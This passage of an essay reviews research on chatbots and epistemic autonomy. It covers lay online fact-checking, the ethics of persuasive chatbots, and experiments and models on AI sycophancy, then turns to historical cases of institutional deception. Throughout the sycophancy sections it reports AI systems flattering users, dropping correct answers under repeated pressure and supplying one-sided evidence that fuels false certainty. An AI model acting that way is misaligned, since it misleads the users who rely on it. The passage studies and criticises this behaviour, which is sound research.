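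Levy rejects the stereotype that people with such views are lazy or credulous. He cites research on groups opposed to mask rules, some of which banned links to other people's interpretations and held tutorials on analysing county-level infection data. In his view this diligence is part of the problem. An amateur who examines technical evidence will find plausible arguments she can't assess, and even experts often can't assess arguments just outside their own specialities. On a question that experts have studied thoroughly, she is more likely to reach the truth by deferring to them.

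He recommends two kinds of research instead. In shallow research, a person consults reliable sources written for the public to find out whom to believe. Someone who comes across the Holocaust denier David Irving should read a popular book by a historian who has examined his claims, rather than go through the archives in Berlin. In exploratory research, a person studies the evidence to understand the accepted view, like a pupil testing Hooke's law, the rule for how far a spring stretches, in a school laboratory. If the result comes out wrong, the pupil suspects her experiment rather than the law.

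Levy accepts that enough failures to confirm an official account can count against it. Suppose someone gives the account odds of 99 to 1 in favour, and an amateur check fails to confirm it 80% of the time if it is true and every time if it is false. Each failure multiplies the odds against the account by 1.25, so it would take 21 independent failures to make the account less likely than not. If the person fails each time because they lack the same skill, the failures count as only one.

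A user who starts at even odds would reach that point after a single failure. Levy's advice therefore works for people who already trust the official account, but it assumes what the others dispute. He also claims that people who rely on themselves tend to do no better than those who rely on an unreliable authority. He offers little evidence for that comparison, though a distrustful user would care about it most.

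He does allow for exceptions. Governments have sometimes created a false appearance of expert agreement, perhaps about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war. AIDS activists learned enough virology that researchers took them seriously, and they made the research more inclusive. The blog post *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy* (2023) uses the activist group ACT UP to argue that laypeople can successfully challenge experts on technical matters, but adds that this probably takes organisation and hard work and is possible only within a narrow area. These activists became better judges of the research by working with experts, which involves much more than searching online.

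Ballantyne and colleagues are more sympathetic to amateur research, but doubt that most people can do it competently without what they call scaffolding: the teachers, feedback, instruments and institutions that researchers rely on to catch mistakes. Without it, beginners can become overconfident. In an experiment by Carmen Sanchez and David Dunning, participants diagnosed fictional patients from symptoms that were helpful but not conclusive. They began cautiously, but after a few cases their confidence rose far above their accuracy.

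Ballantyne and colleagues recommend humble inquiry, in which people ask whether they are competent to answer a question and act accordingly, sometimes by deferring to an expert or by learning a skill first. They don't conclude that people should stop doing their own research, partly because they suspect that criticism makes some people more committed to it. Someone who hears that she isn't qualified to look into a treatment may take it as an attack on thinking for herself.

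### Experiments on searching online

*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence on what happens when ordinary people check a claim. The researchers ran five experiments in the United States between late 2019 and late 2021. In each, they chose popular recent articles from mainstream and low-quality outlets, and a panel of professional fact-checkers judged whether each article's main claim was true. Participants rated the same articles, with or without encouragement to search online first.

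The table shows how searching changed the share of ratings that called an article true, in percentage points.

| Experiment | Comparison | People who rated false articles | Change for false articles | Change for true articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: new articles | Searchers and non-searchers | 1,748 | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2: new articles | Same people before and after searching | 1,010 | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) |
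| 3: articles from experiment 2, months later | Same people before and after searching | 982 | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4: new articles about COVID-19 | Same people before and after searching | 386 | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) |
| 5: new articles, with searches recorded | Searchers and non-searchers | 1,072 | +10.7 | +15 |

In the first experiment, the share of false articles that people rated true rose from about 30% to 36%. In the second, 17.6% of those who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed to false.

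Searching seems to have made people readier to believe whatever they had just read, rather than simply worse at telling true from false. In the first and fifth experiments, belief in true articles rose by at least as much as belief in false ones. It rose by less in the other three, but those compared people's first answers with their second, and some people might have changed their minds on a second look even without searching. Being readier to believe is harmless if most of what people read is true, but not if they are checking a rumour.

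In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded what Google showed each participant. Searchers were more likely to believe false articles if at least a tenth of their results came from unreliable sites, but not if they saw only highly reliable ones. When people searched for a false article's headline or web address, 77% of searches returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. For an article claiming that the United States faced an "engineered famine", 63% of searches that included "engineered" returned an unreliable site, while none of the searches that included "famine" but not "engineered" did. Aslett and colleagues call these gaps in reliable coverage "data voids". They caution that this part of the evidence is only correlational, because people who choose different search terms may differ in other ways.

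The fact-checkers often disagreed. When Aslett and colleagues kept only the false articles on which the verdict did not depend on a single fact-checker, the four results they tested were in the same direction as before, but two were no longer statistically significant. A smaller study, *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, found the opposite effect. Its 104 participants rated misleading videos as less credible after searching online, with the average score for content falling from 2.2 to 1.9. They had been sceptical of the videos from the start, which may have led them to look for rebuttals.

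A chatbot that searches the web for the user's own words, such as a phrase that only anti-vaccine sites use, may find the same unreliable pages the user would and summarise them fluently. It may find evidence the user would have missed if it separates the medical claim from the loaded wording. Aslett's participants used ordinary Google searches, so their results can't show which outcome is more common with chatbots. They do show that telling distrustful users to check claims online is not enough to protect their judgement.

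### The objection to a chatbot that sets out to change minds

If people often reach wrong conclusions on their own, a developer might build a chatbot to lead them to the right belief. This risks epistemic paternalism, which means interfering with how people inquire or form beliefs, without their consent, in order to improve those beliefs. The standard example, from Alvin Goldman, is the rules judges use to keep prejudicial evidence from jurors, who may reach the correct verdict more often when they hear less.

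The United States accepts reports of health problems after vaccination from anyone, whether or not a vaccine caused the problem. Many people mistake the total for a count of vaccine injuries, so a developer might have a chatbot leave it out. Users might then have more accurate beliefs about vaccines, but they would not understand why the total is misleading and might feel deceived when they came across it elsewhere.

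Matheson and Lougheed point out that the usual defence of paternalism assumes that truth is the main goal of inquiry. A person can collect truths by believing whatever a reliable source tells her and still have little idea how they fit together. The courtroom is an unusual case. Liz Jackson, in another chapter of their collection, notes that rules of evidence also have a moral purpose, since convicting an innocent person is a serious wrong. She doubts that epistemic paternalism is ever justified once everything is taken into account.

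Even a chatbot that leaves nothing out raises a problem of consent. A user who asks for unbiased evidence has agreed to hear evidence against her own view, but not to a conversation designed to lead her to a particular belief. The participants in the 2024 debunking experiments had not agreed to such a conversation either.

Hiding the aim also deprives users of information they need to weigh what they hear. People discount a salesperson's praise because they know the salesperson would praise the product whether or not it was good. A user can't make the same adjustment if she doesn't know that a chatbot will argue against her theory whatever the facts are.

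The objection about respect applies even when the chatbot is right. A system whose only goal is to weaken a false belief would use good arguments only when they worked better than flattery or misleading anecdotes. Someone who loses a false belief this way has been managed, and the same method could lead them into a false belief.

The most developed defence of paternalism is Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij's 2013 book *Epistemic Paternalism: A Defence*. He argues that people are biased and too confident in their own reasoning, so they can't be relied on to correct themselves or to accept help voluntarily. The beginners in Sanchez and Dunning's experiment fit that description. But he accepts interference only when the evidence makes it highly likely that it will leave everyone it affects better informed.

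Persuasive chatbots don't yet meet that condition. The 2024 experiments included too few true conspiracies to show whether an AI told to persuade people would talk them out of true beliefs. In the Kirk experiment, the model sometimes denied that the murder had happened. Even a large average improvement doesn't show that everyone benefited. Ahlstrom-Vij's argument also supports correcting the chatbot's developers, who may be as overconfident as its users.

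A better defence of the debunking dialogues is that offering someone reasons is not manipulation. Participants could read the arguments, object to them and reject them, and most ended the conversation still leaning towards their theory. Levy describes J. Adam Carter's account, on which a belief is autonomous only if it did not come about by bypassing the person's cognitive faculties. An argument that a person understands and accepts doesn't bypass them. A chatbot that presents counterevidence also gives the user more to consider, unlike a judge who excludes evidence from a jury.

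This defence is convincing but incomplete, because choosing which reasons to offer is also a way of controlling what someone considers. A barrister gives only one side's reasons, which is acceptable because the jury knows her role and hears from an opponent. A user alone with a chatbot may have neither safeguard. But a chatbot that withheld counterevidence for fear of being paternalistic would control the evidence just as much, and would leave the user with only the side she already knew.

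So the paternalism objection rules out hidden aims and one-sided selection, but it doesn't rule out telling users that they are wrong and why. Later experiments by Costello's team suggest that a chatbot may lose little by giving up persuasion. Robert Mark Simpson, also in Matheson and Lougheed's collection, argues that people who control information can help inquirers more by consulting them about their interests. A chatbot can do this by asking what made the user suspicious.

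### Four tests

These arguments suggest four tests of whether a chatbot is supporting a user's epistemic autonomy.

1. **The user can see and weigh the reasons.** The reply gives the evidence and says where it comes from, in terms the user can follow. If it asks her to rely on an agency or a study, it explains why that source would be likely to know and to report the truth. Researchers could test this by asking users afterwards why they changed their minds, and by checking whether they reject a bad argument for the same conclusion.

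2. **The model's aim is open.** The user knows whether the system is there to inform, persuade, sell or keep her company. A useful check is whether she would feel tricked if she read the system prompt. Openness might make a chatbot less persuasive, but that would not justify concealing its purpose.

3. **Reliance matches reliability.** Users rely on the chatbot more where it is more often right. Someone who accepts nearly everything it says about both a well-studied vaccine and last night's shooting fails this test, and so does someone who rejects nearly everything. Measuring it requires a mixture of correct and incorrect answers, since a study in which the AI is always right can't distinguish good judgement from blind trust.

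4. **The user's own competence does not shrink.** After using the chatbot, people can still judge new claims without it at least as well as before. They should have to judge true claims as well as false ones, because someone who has merely become more suspicious will reject both. A single conversation is also too short to reveal a gradual loss of skill.

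## The case that chatbots reinforce what users already believe

In the debunking dialogues, researchers told the chatbot to argue against the user's belief. Ordinary chatbots have no such instruction and tend to agree with the user. People who study sycophancy worry that users who hear their own view repeated back will mistake the repetition for independent support.

### Why training on approval produces agreement

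Sycophancy comes largely from training on raters' preferences. Suppose a rater who doubts a vaccine compares a reply that supports her doubt with one that disputes it. If she can't check the medical claims, she may choose the reply that sounds more sensible, which will often be the one she already agrees with. Training rewards the chatbot for producing the kind of reply raters choose, so a mild preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the chatbot.

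Sharma and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that leading models shifted their answers towards users' views, and that people's recorded preferences can favour a reply that agrees with them even when it is no more truthful. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, because it had become "overly flattering or agreeable". Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, quote the company admitting that tuning the model for short-term satisfaction had made its replies "overly supportive but disingenuous".

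Raters' approval may not be the only reason chatbots reinforce users' beliefs. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) suggest that a model may treat a request for help with an idea as a request to support it. A model trained to continue text plausibly may also favour examples that fit what the user has just said. Better raters might not fix either problem.

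### How often chatbots give way

The most recent detailed figures come from Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They tested GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, with no added instructions and with each of three system prompts. One prompt told it to put accuracy before agreement, another told it to be supportive and criticise only gently, and the third told it to agree even when that made its answers less accurate.

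Without added instructions, the model agreed with the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time on three sets of two-option questions. A model that ignored the user's view would have agreed about half the time. The table shows some of the other results.

| Measure | Told to be accurate | No added instructions | Told to be supportive | Told to agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers after repeated challenges | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
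| Replies that avoided direct disagreement | 54.4% | 81.1% | 90.8% | 90.5% |
| Replies that accepted the user's assumptions | 20.3% | 50.5% | 58.8% | 71.6% |
| Correct answers to general-knowledge questions, without any pressure | 53.0% | 54.3% | 53.6% | 53.6% |

The last row shows that the instructions hardly affected the model's knowledge. They did change how readily it abandoned correct answers when a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong one. A developer can therefore reduce sycophancy considerably with a paragraph of instructions, although even the version told to be accurate was wrong nearly a fifth of the time after repeated challenges.

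A single challenge had much less effect. The four versions abandoned a correct answer between 3% and 10% of the time when the user suggested a wrong one, and between 4% and 15% of the time when the user only questioned the answer.

Repeating a false claim without arguing for it has less effect still. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues gave seven models 100 false statements, such as "All fungi are plants", 50 times each. GPT-3.5 affirmed 3 of the statements the first time and 18 by the fiftieth. Overall, it affirmed false statements in 12.3% of its replies, compared with 3.1% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.08% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some models switched back and forth between accepting and rejecting the same statement, and they were more likely to affirm obscure claims than famous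 ones. A chatbot may therefore keep rejecting a well-known vaccine myth but come to accept a false allegation about what one company's managers knew in a particular year. Companies have since replaced all the models in the experiment with better ones.

Agreement is more common when users describe their own behaviour. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute, using only posts where the forum had blamed the poster. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time. For general requests for advice, however, Cheng and colleagues counted only replies that explicitly endorsed or rejected what the user had done. For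 the typical model, that was 885 of 3,027 replies, so the figures for these requests describe only the minority of replies that took a clear side.

### Praising a user and declining to disagree

*Feeling Right vs. Being Right* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes active sycophancy, which is praise and agreement, from passive sycophancy, which is withholding disagreement out of apparent respect for the user's autonomy. The distinction comes from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who held that people want both approval from others and freedom from interference. An actively sycophantic reply to the vaccine message would congratulate the user for seeing through the official line, while a passively sycophantic one might say that people have many views on vaccines and only the user can decide what to believe.

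Ryu and colleagues asked 31 people in Korea to discuss three moral dilemmas with GPT-4o, such as whether to tell a friend that her fiancé has been unfaithful. Each participant used an actively sycophantic version, a passively sycophantic version and a balanced version that raised points on both sides. Participants changed their choice in only 3.2% of sessions, but their confidence in their choice rose by 9.0 points out of 100 with the active version, 8.4 with the passive one and 4.7 with the balanced one. They also reported less open-minded thinking after using either sycophantic version. In interviews, most found the passive chatbot insincere, though some took its silence as approval.

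This study was small, and its dilemmas had no correct answer. But Cheng and colleagues noticed something similar in their own experiments, where readers often took replies meant to be neutral as agreement. Users may therefore think a chatbot agrees with them even when it avoids taking a position.

Passive sycophancy is probably worse on a factual question than on a moral dilemma. A friend who says "it's your decision" about a wedding may have nothing more useful to add. A chatbot that says it about vaccine safety sounds respectful of the user's judgement but withholds trial results and death rates that would inform it. In Naveed and Fain's tests, the model without added instructions avoided direct disagreement in four out of five replies, which suggests that this form is at least as common as open flattery.

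### How agreement creates certainty without knowledge

Batista and Griffiths prove that a sycophantic chatbot can mislead even a user who reasons perfectly. Their user has some initial information, d0, and several possible explanations for it. She gives each explanation h a probability, p(h | d0). She then tells the chatbot one explanation, h*, and is more likely to choose one she thinks is more probable. The chatbot replies with a piece of evidence, d1.

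An unbiased chatbot would ignore h* and draw its evidence from the world. Over many replies, the user would come to favour the explanation whose predictions best match what really happens. A sycophantic chatbot draws its evidence from p(d | h*) instead, which is the evidence one would expect to see if the user were right. The user doesn't know this, so she updates in the normal way:

p(h | d0, d1) = p(d1 | h) × p(h | d0) ÷ Σ p(d1 | h′) p(h′ | d0)

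The denominator sums over every explanation h′ she is considering, which gives the probability she assigned to this evidence before seeing it.

Now suppose that many users start with the same beliefs and each talks to the same kind of chatbot. A user names h* with probability p(h* | d0), and the chatbot then produces d1 with probability p(d1 | h*). The chance that a randomly chosen user sees d1 is therefore Σ p(d1 | h*) p(h* | d0), with the sum running over every explanation she might have named. This is the same sum as the one under the division sign. To find the users' average belief after the reply, one multiplies the updated belief by the chance of seeing d1 and adds up the results for every possible d1. The two sums cancel, which leaves

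average p(h | d0, d1) = Σ p(d1 | h) p(h | d0) = p(h | d0)

The last step works because the sum now runs over every possible d1, whose probabilities add up to 1. On average, then, the users believe exactly what they believed before, and the same argument applies to each further reply.

Individual users do change, however. Suppose two users start at even odds on whether an agency hid its data, and each piece of evidence favours one answer by 4 to 1. If the first user says the agency hid the data, the chatbot will supply evidence of a cover-up about four times out of five. After four replies for a cover-up and one against, her odds are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 ÷ 4 = 64 to 1, a probability of 98.5%. If the second user says the agency was honest, he will typically end up just as sure of that. Their average belief is still 50%, and neither has learned anything about the agency. They counted each reply as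 4-to-1 evidence, but its likelihood ratio was really 1 because it depended on what they had said and not on what the agency did.

The proof describes an extreme case. Real chatbots have learned a great deal about the world, and the user's opinion alone never determines their evidence. The proof also assumes that the user doesn't know the chatbot is sycophantic.

### A number game

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea with a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. A participant sees the numbers 2, 4, 6 and has to work out the rule behind them. Many guess something like "numbers that increase by two" and look for examples that fit, such as 8, 10, 12. In this version, the rule was that all three numbers are even, so participants who test only examples that fit the narrower guess can never discover that it is wrong.

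The researchers recruited 557 people, who each saw the sequence 2, 4, 6 and then two more sequences from a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. After each sequence, participants stated their guess at the underlying rule and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. One version of the chatbot had no instructions on how to choose the sequences, and another had instructions to validate the participant's thinking. Of the other three versions, one gave sequences that fitted the participant's guess, one gave sequences that broke it, and one gave random sequences of even numbers.

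| Chatbot | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Sequences that broke the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Told to validate | 11.8% | not given |
| Sequences that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on sequences | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used the chatbot without special instructions became slightly more confident, although about 94% of them had the wrong rule. Those who saw random even numbers found the rule five times as often, and many of the rest realised that their guess was wrong.

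The evidence for the individual comparisons is mixed. Batista and Griffiths had predicted that sequences fitting the guess would lead to fewer discoveries than sequences breaking it. The rates were 8.4% and 14.1%, but the difference was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference between the fitting sequences and the uninstructed chatbot. The uninstructed chatbot did worse than the one that broke guesses, but the difference was significant only on a one-sided test, which checks for a difference in the predicted direction alone. The large gap between 5.9% and 29.5% is very unlikely to be chance, but the researchers had not planned that comparison. More people also dropped out when they saw random numbers, with 16% giving no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed.

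The chatbot's effect on confidence is clearer, and it didn't depend on praise or falsehood. Every sequence was supposed to be a true example of the rule, but the chatbot misled people through its choice of examples, perhaps only because it was trying to be helpful. Something similar could happen to a user who asks for evidence that agencies hid vaccine injuries and receives five accurate stories of officials withholding something.

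### Why warnings and accuracy may not be enough

A chatbot that agrees only some of the time can also lead a careful reasoner astray, according to Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. Reports of people who developed extraordinary beliefs during long conversations with chatbots prompted their work. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, came to believe within weeks that he was trapped in a false universe. The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 such cases. These cases can't show how often this happens or how many people would have become deluded anyway, so Chandra and colleagues used a simulation to test whether sycophancy could be a cause.

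The simulated user starts out thinking that vaccines are equally likely to be safe or dangerous. In the simulation, they are safe. In each round she says that they are safe or dangerous, choosing each answer with the probability she currently gives it. The chatbot has two news items, for instance a study of vaccines and autism and a report of a child's reaction to a flu shot. Each item points towards the truth with probability 3/5, so it has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. With probability π, the chatbot tells the user whatever would most support the view she has just expressed, inventing it if necessary. Otherwise it reports one of the two items at random.

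Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user becomes at least 99% sure of the false answer within 100 rounds. From even odds, this takes 12 more misleading replies than accurate ones, because each misleading reply multiplies the odds by 1.5, and 12 of them raise the odds to about 130 to 1, past the 99 to 1 required. They ran 10,000 conversations at each of 11 rates of sycophancy. Hardly any users spiralled when the chatbot was always impartial, while half did when it was always sycophantic, and even a 10% rate of sycophancy made spirals detectably more common. A chatbot that made up random claims did less harm than one that made up agreeable ones, because a user who hears agreement that vaccines are dangerous is more likely to say so in the next round, and then hears it again.

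The researchers then tried two remedies. When they stopped the chatbot from inventing anything, fewer users spiralled, but the rate still rose with π. If the study found no link with autism and the child had a severe allergic reaction, the chatbot could still mention only the child's reaction. When they instead made users aware that the chatbot might be sycophantic, the rate fell much further. Users could detect very sycophantic chatbots, but moderately sycophantic ones still caused more spirals than an impartial one. The two remedies also partly worked against each other, because users who knew about sycophancy found it harder to detect in a chatbot that selected true facts than in one that invented things.

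An ideal reasoner who knows the chatbot's method can still go wrong, because an honest chatbot would also give her a run of agreeable replies if she were right. But probability theory limits how often this can happen. If she starts at even odds and is right about how such chatbots work, she can become 99% sure of a falsehood at most about 1% of the time, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she thought equally likely. The informed user in the simulation therefore rarely fails. Chandra and colleagues accept that the remaining increase in failures is sometimes small, but point out that even a small rate among a billion users would affect a great many people.

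The simulation may also overstate how sycophantic real chatbots are. Chandra and colleagues estimate π, the rate of sycophancy, at 50% to 70%, based on tests by Fanous and colleagues. According to Batista and Griffiths, models in those tests gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in only 14.7% of cases. The simulated user also has no source except the chatbot, whereas most people could ask a doctor or read a newspaper. Having no other source is a more realistic assumption for someone who has already ruled both out.

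### What agreement does to people's opinions

Experiments with people support part of this account. In two experiments, Cheng and colleagues asked 1,605 participants to imagine themselves in a dispute that online readers had judged to be their fault. Those who then read a reply taking their side rated themselves more in the right than those who read a critical reply, by 1.5 to 2 points on a seven-point scale. In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds, and the difference was 1 point. In all three, participants who heard agreement were also less willing to apologise or make amends. Whether the reply was warm or machine-like made no difference to these judgements, nor did whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it.

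Participants also trusted the agreeable chatbot more, by 6% to 9%, and were 13% more willing to use it again. In an earlier version of the paper under the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that people described the agreeable chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the critical one. They apparently couldn't tell from the conversation that the agreeable chatbot had instructions to take their side.

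The earlier version also shows why the size of these effects is hard to interpret. The researchers told the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so the experiment compares automatic approval with automatic condemnation. Without a group that talked to nobody, it can't show whether agreement made people surer of themselves or criticism made them less sure.

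Political opinions are closer to distrust of institutions than private quarrels are. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics, including gun rights and abortion, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*. Short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while a disagreeable chatbot had the opposite effect. Participants preferred the sycophantic chatbot and saw it as unbiased, but saw the disagreeable one as highly biased. Users who ask for unbiased evidence may therefore choose a sycophantic chatbot if they judge replies by how fair they feel.

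Rathje and colleagues also tested praise and the selection of facts separately. They found that one-sided facts made attitudes more extreme, while validation made the conversation more enjoyable. This fits the number game, where the choice of examples affected beliefs without any flattery. So a developer could remove the compliments that users complain about without preventing most of the damage to their beliefs.

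Removing a chatbot's compliments might even make the problem harder to notice, because people seem less suspicious of agreement when it comes without praise. Sun and Wang had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot that either moved towards their opinion or stayed balanced, and whose tone was either complimentary or neutral. When the chatbot was complimentary, moving towards the user's opinion made it seem less authentic and lowered trust. When its tone was neutral, the same shift made it seem more authentic and raised trust.

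Naveed and Fain found the same preference for agreement but little effect on opinions. They had 200 people discuss three policies, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. On five-point scales, participants rated the version told to be accurate 3.7 for trust and 3.8 for satisfaction, compared with 4.3 and 4.4 for the version without added instructions. Participants changed their opinion in about 37% of discussions, and the version they talked to made no significant difference. They lost confidence in 14% of discussions with the accurate version and 4% with the version without added instructions, but that result became uncertain once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The instructions changed the chatbot's tone as well as its willingness to disagree, so participants may have disliked its tone more than its honesty.

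### A sycophantic chatbot that moderated people's choices

The strongest evidence against this concern comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). They gave about 1,500 Americans 10 decision tasks each from a set of 30, and most of the tasks were for real money. The tasks included dividing money with a stranger, investing in shares, estimating a tax bill and judging a policy that would raise both incomes and prices. They took the whole set from an earlier project to avoid choosing tasks that suited their argument.

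After reading about a task, participants said which way they were leaning. They then either decided immediately or first discussed the decision with a chatbot for up to four minutes. The chatbot was GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, with instructions meant to imitate an ordinary consumer product. In a third version, the researchers also told it to help participants feel confident in their leaning.

The ordinary version of the chatbot was sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann listed 201 considerations that might bear on the decisions and used another AI to identify which ones came up. They checked a sample of that AI's ratings against those of human assistants. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration if it supported the participant's leaning, and 62% of the considerations it raised did so. It also tended to agree with participants and flatter them in all 30 tasks.

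The chatbot nevertheless moved people away from their initial leanings. Without a chatbot, people who leaned towards a higher number and people who leaned towards a lower one ended up 1.03 standard deviations apart. Talking to the chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth. The narrowing was statistically significant at the 10% level in 10 tasks. The chatbot widened the gap significantly, at the same level, in only one task, which asked what people would pay for coffee. The effect didn't differ detectably between moral and non-moral tasks, or between tasks with and without a correct answer.

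Few specialists had expected this. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people further in the direction they were leaning.

But sycophancy almost eliminated the moderating effect. When the researchers told the chatbot to build up participants' confidence, 77% of the considerations it raised supported the side they already leaned toward. Even this version did not push people further apart than having no chatbot.

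The most likely explanation is that people had already thought of some reasons for their own leaning, so the opposing reasons were more often new to them. A chatbot may therefore change a decision when 38% of what it raises supports the other side. In Batista and Griffiths' terms, this chatbot drew much of its evidence from somewhere other than the user's hypothesis. In tasks with a correct answer, participants' errors were also 0.12 standard deviations smaller after they talked to it, which suggests that they learned something.

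The chatbot might merely have made choices more random. This could look like moderation in tasks with only two options, where a person who already prefers one can only move towards the other. Conlon and Schwardmann found some sign of this. When they replaced the choices in those tasks with participants' certainty about them, the overall effect fell to 0.13 standard deviations but did not disappear. Randomness would not explain the smaller errors either.

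Their results also cast some doubt on the idea that companies will make chatbots ever more sycophantic because users like it. Participants found the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Naveed and Fain likewise found no significant gain in ratings when they made an ordinary model more agreeable. Users seem to prefer agreement to criticism, but they don't seem to want more agreement than current products provide. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent their opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy since 2024, which is reassuring about the industry's direction. But every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it, so no company in the sample had solved the problem.

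### Whether either result applies to distrust of institutions

The experiments conflict less than they appear to because they make different comparisons. Cheng's team compared a chatbot that approves with one that condemns, and Batista and Griffiths compared an ordinary chatbot with random examples. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with no chatbot. None of the other experiments shows an ordinary chatbot making opinions more extreme than no conversation would. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, even the political experiments by Rathje and colleagues found no effect from standard models, only from some models with special instructions. The case that chatbots reinforce beliefs is therefore strongest for products designed to be agreeable, such as companion apps, and weaker for general assistants.

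But the participants who moved towards the middle had formed their leanings a few minutes earlier, about matters such as lottery tickets and coffee. Conlon and Schwardmann say that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identity or self-image is at stake. None of the 30 tasks resembles the case of someone who has distrusted health agencies for years, and who may have friends who share the view and a painful experience behind it.

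Such a user may also receive less opposing evidence. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants told the chatbot which way they were leaning, but they didn't tell it which sources to avoid. If a user asks for an answer without the official line, the chatbot may leave out many of the studies that count against the user's suspicion. A chatbot that complies starts to resemble the one in Chandra's simulation that never lies but mentions only the facts that suit the user. Even if the chatbot includes official evidence, a user who expects agencies to mislead may reasonably give it little weight.

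Specific counterevidence did lower belief in the debunking dialogues, which is some reason for optimism. But the chatbot in those dialogues was instructed to argue, so the results don't show whether an ordinary chatbot would offer the counterevidence without such instructions.

The answer may differ for the two parts of the vaccine message. There are published data on how often the vaccines cause serious harm, which makes that question similar to the tasks in which Conlon and Schwardmann's participants became more accurate, and chatbots are less likely to give in to users on well-known facts. It is harder to establish what officials knew and chose to hide, and a chatbot could fill a long conversation with true stories of official secrecy. The same user could end up with a more accurate view of the vaccines while becoming more certain of a cover-up than the evidence justifies.

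## The case that distrust of institutions can be reasonable

In most research on sycophancy, the user's starting view was either wrong or little better than a guess. Some people have better grounds for distrusting institutions. Governments and health agencies have deceived the public about medical matters, in some cases for decades, and someone who knows this has reason to begin a conversation about vaccines with less trust than someone who doesn't.

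### Suspicions that were right

In 1932 the US Public Health Service began observing about 600 Black men in and around Tuskegee, Alabama, some 400 of whom had syphilis. Its doctors told the men they were treating them for "bad blood", but their aim was to record how untreated syphilis progresses. When penicillin became the standard treatment in the 1940s, the doctors kept it from the men. In 1969 the CDC, by then responsible for the study, asked a panel of experts to review it, and most favoured continuing. The study ended only in 1972, after Peter Buxtun, a former employee of the service, told a journalist about it.

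The doctors who ran the Tuskegee study deceived the men in it but hardly hid it from their colleagues, reporting on it in medical journals from 1936 onwards. Many people knew about the study, and few of them objected. This weakens a common argument against conspiracy theories, that too many people would have had to keep the secret.

The CIA did hide MK-Ultra, the mind-control programme that some participants in the 2024 debunking experiments had named. From 1953, its researchers gave LSD and other drugs to people who often didn't know what they were taking. In 1973 the agency's director, Richard Helms, ordered staff to destroy the files. Much of what historians know comes from about 20,000 pages, mostly financial records, that survived because they were stored elsewhere. Anyone who asked the CIA for documents in 1974 would have found very little, and might have wrongly concluded that there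 was nothing to find.

In 2011 the CIA also organised a hepatitis B vaccination campaign in Abbottabad, Pakistan, as cover for an attempt to collect DNA from Osama bin Laden's family. A resident who suspected that foreign spies were behind the campaign would have been right. Three years later the White House said that the CIA would no longer use vaccination programmes in this way.

These cases are evidence about how likely an institution is to reassure people when the truth is bad, not evidence that the COVID-19 vaccines are dangerous. In the Tuskegee study, the Public Health Service deceived poor Black men in the segregated South, before federal law protected research subjects. The study is therefore stronger evidence about how US authorities treated people with little power than about how the CDC handles a vaccine that most of the country received. The cases are also a selected sample,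 because people remember scandals longer than true announcements. To judge how often these institutions deceive people, a user who knows of ten deceptions would also need a rough idea of how many honest statements the same institutions made.

### Trust and trustworthiness

In her book *Vaccine Hesitancy* (2021), the philosopher Maya Goldenberg argues that people hesitate over vaccines mainly because they don't trust the institutions that develop, test and recommend them. She rejects the usual explanations that people don't understand the science, are too biased to accept it, or no longer value expertise. The reasons she gives for their distrust include racism in medicine and drug companies' influence on research.

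If she is right, an agency can't fix the problem just by publishing more facts, because people doubt the agency itself. Facts did lower belief in conspiracy theories in the debunking dialogues, but this doesn't clearly count against her, because the facts came from a chatbot rather than an agency and the conversations barely changed how much people trusted institutions. KFF's finding that adults without a trusted health provider lean more towards a vaccine myth also fits her account, though this is only a correlation. Her account does less to separate distrust that an institution has earned from distrust that began with a false story about it, and a chatbot would need to treat these differently.

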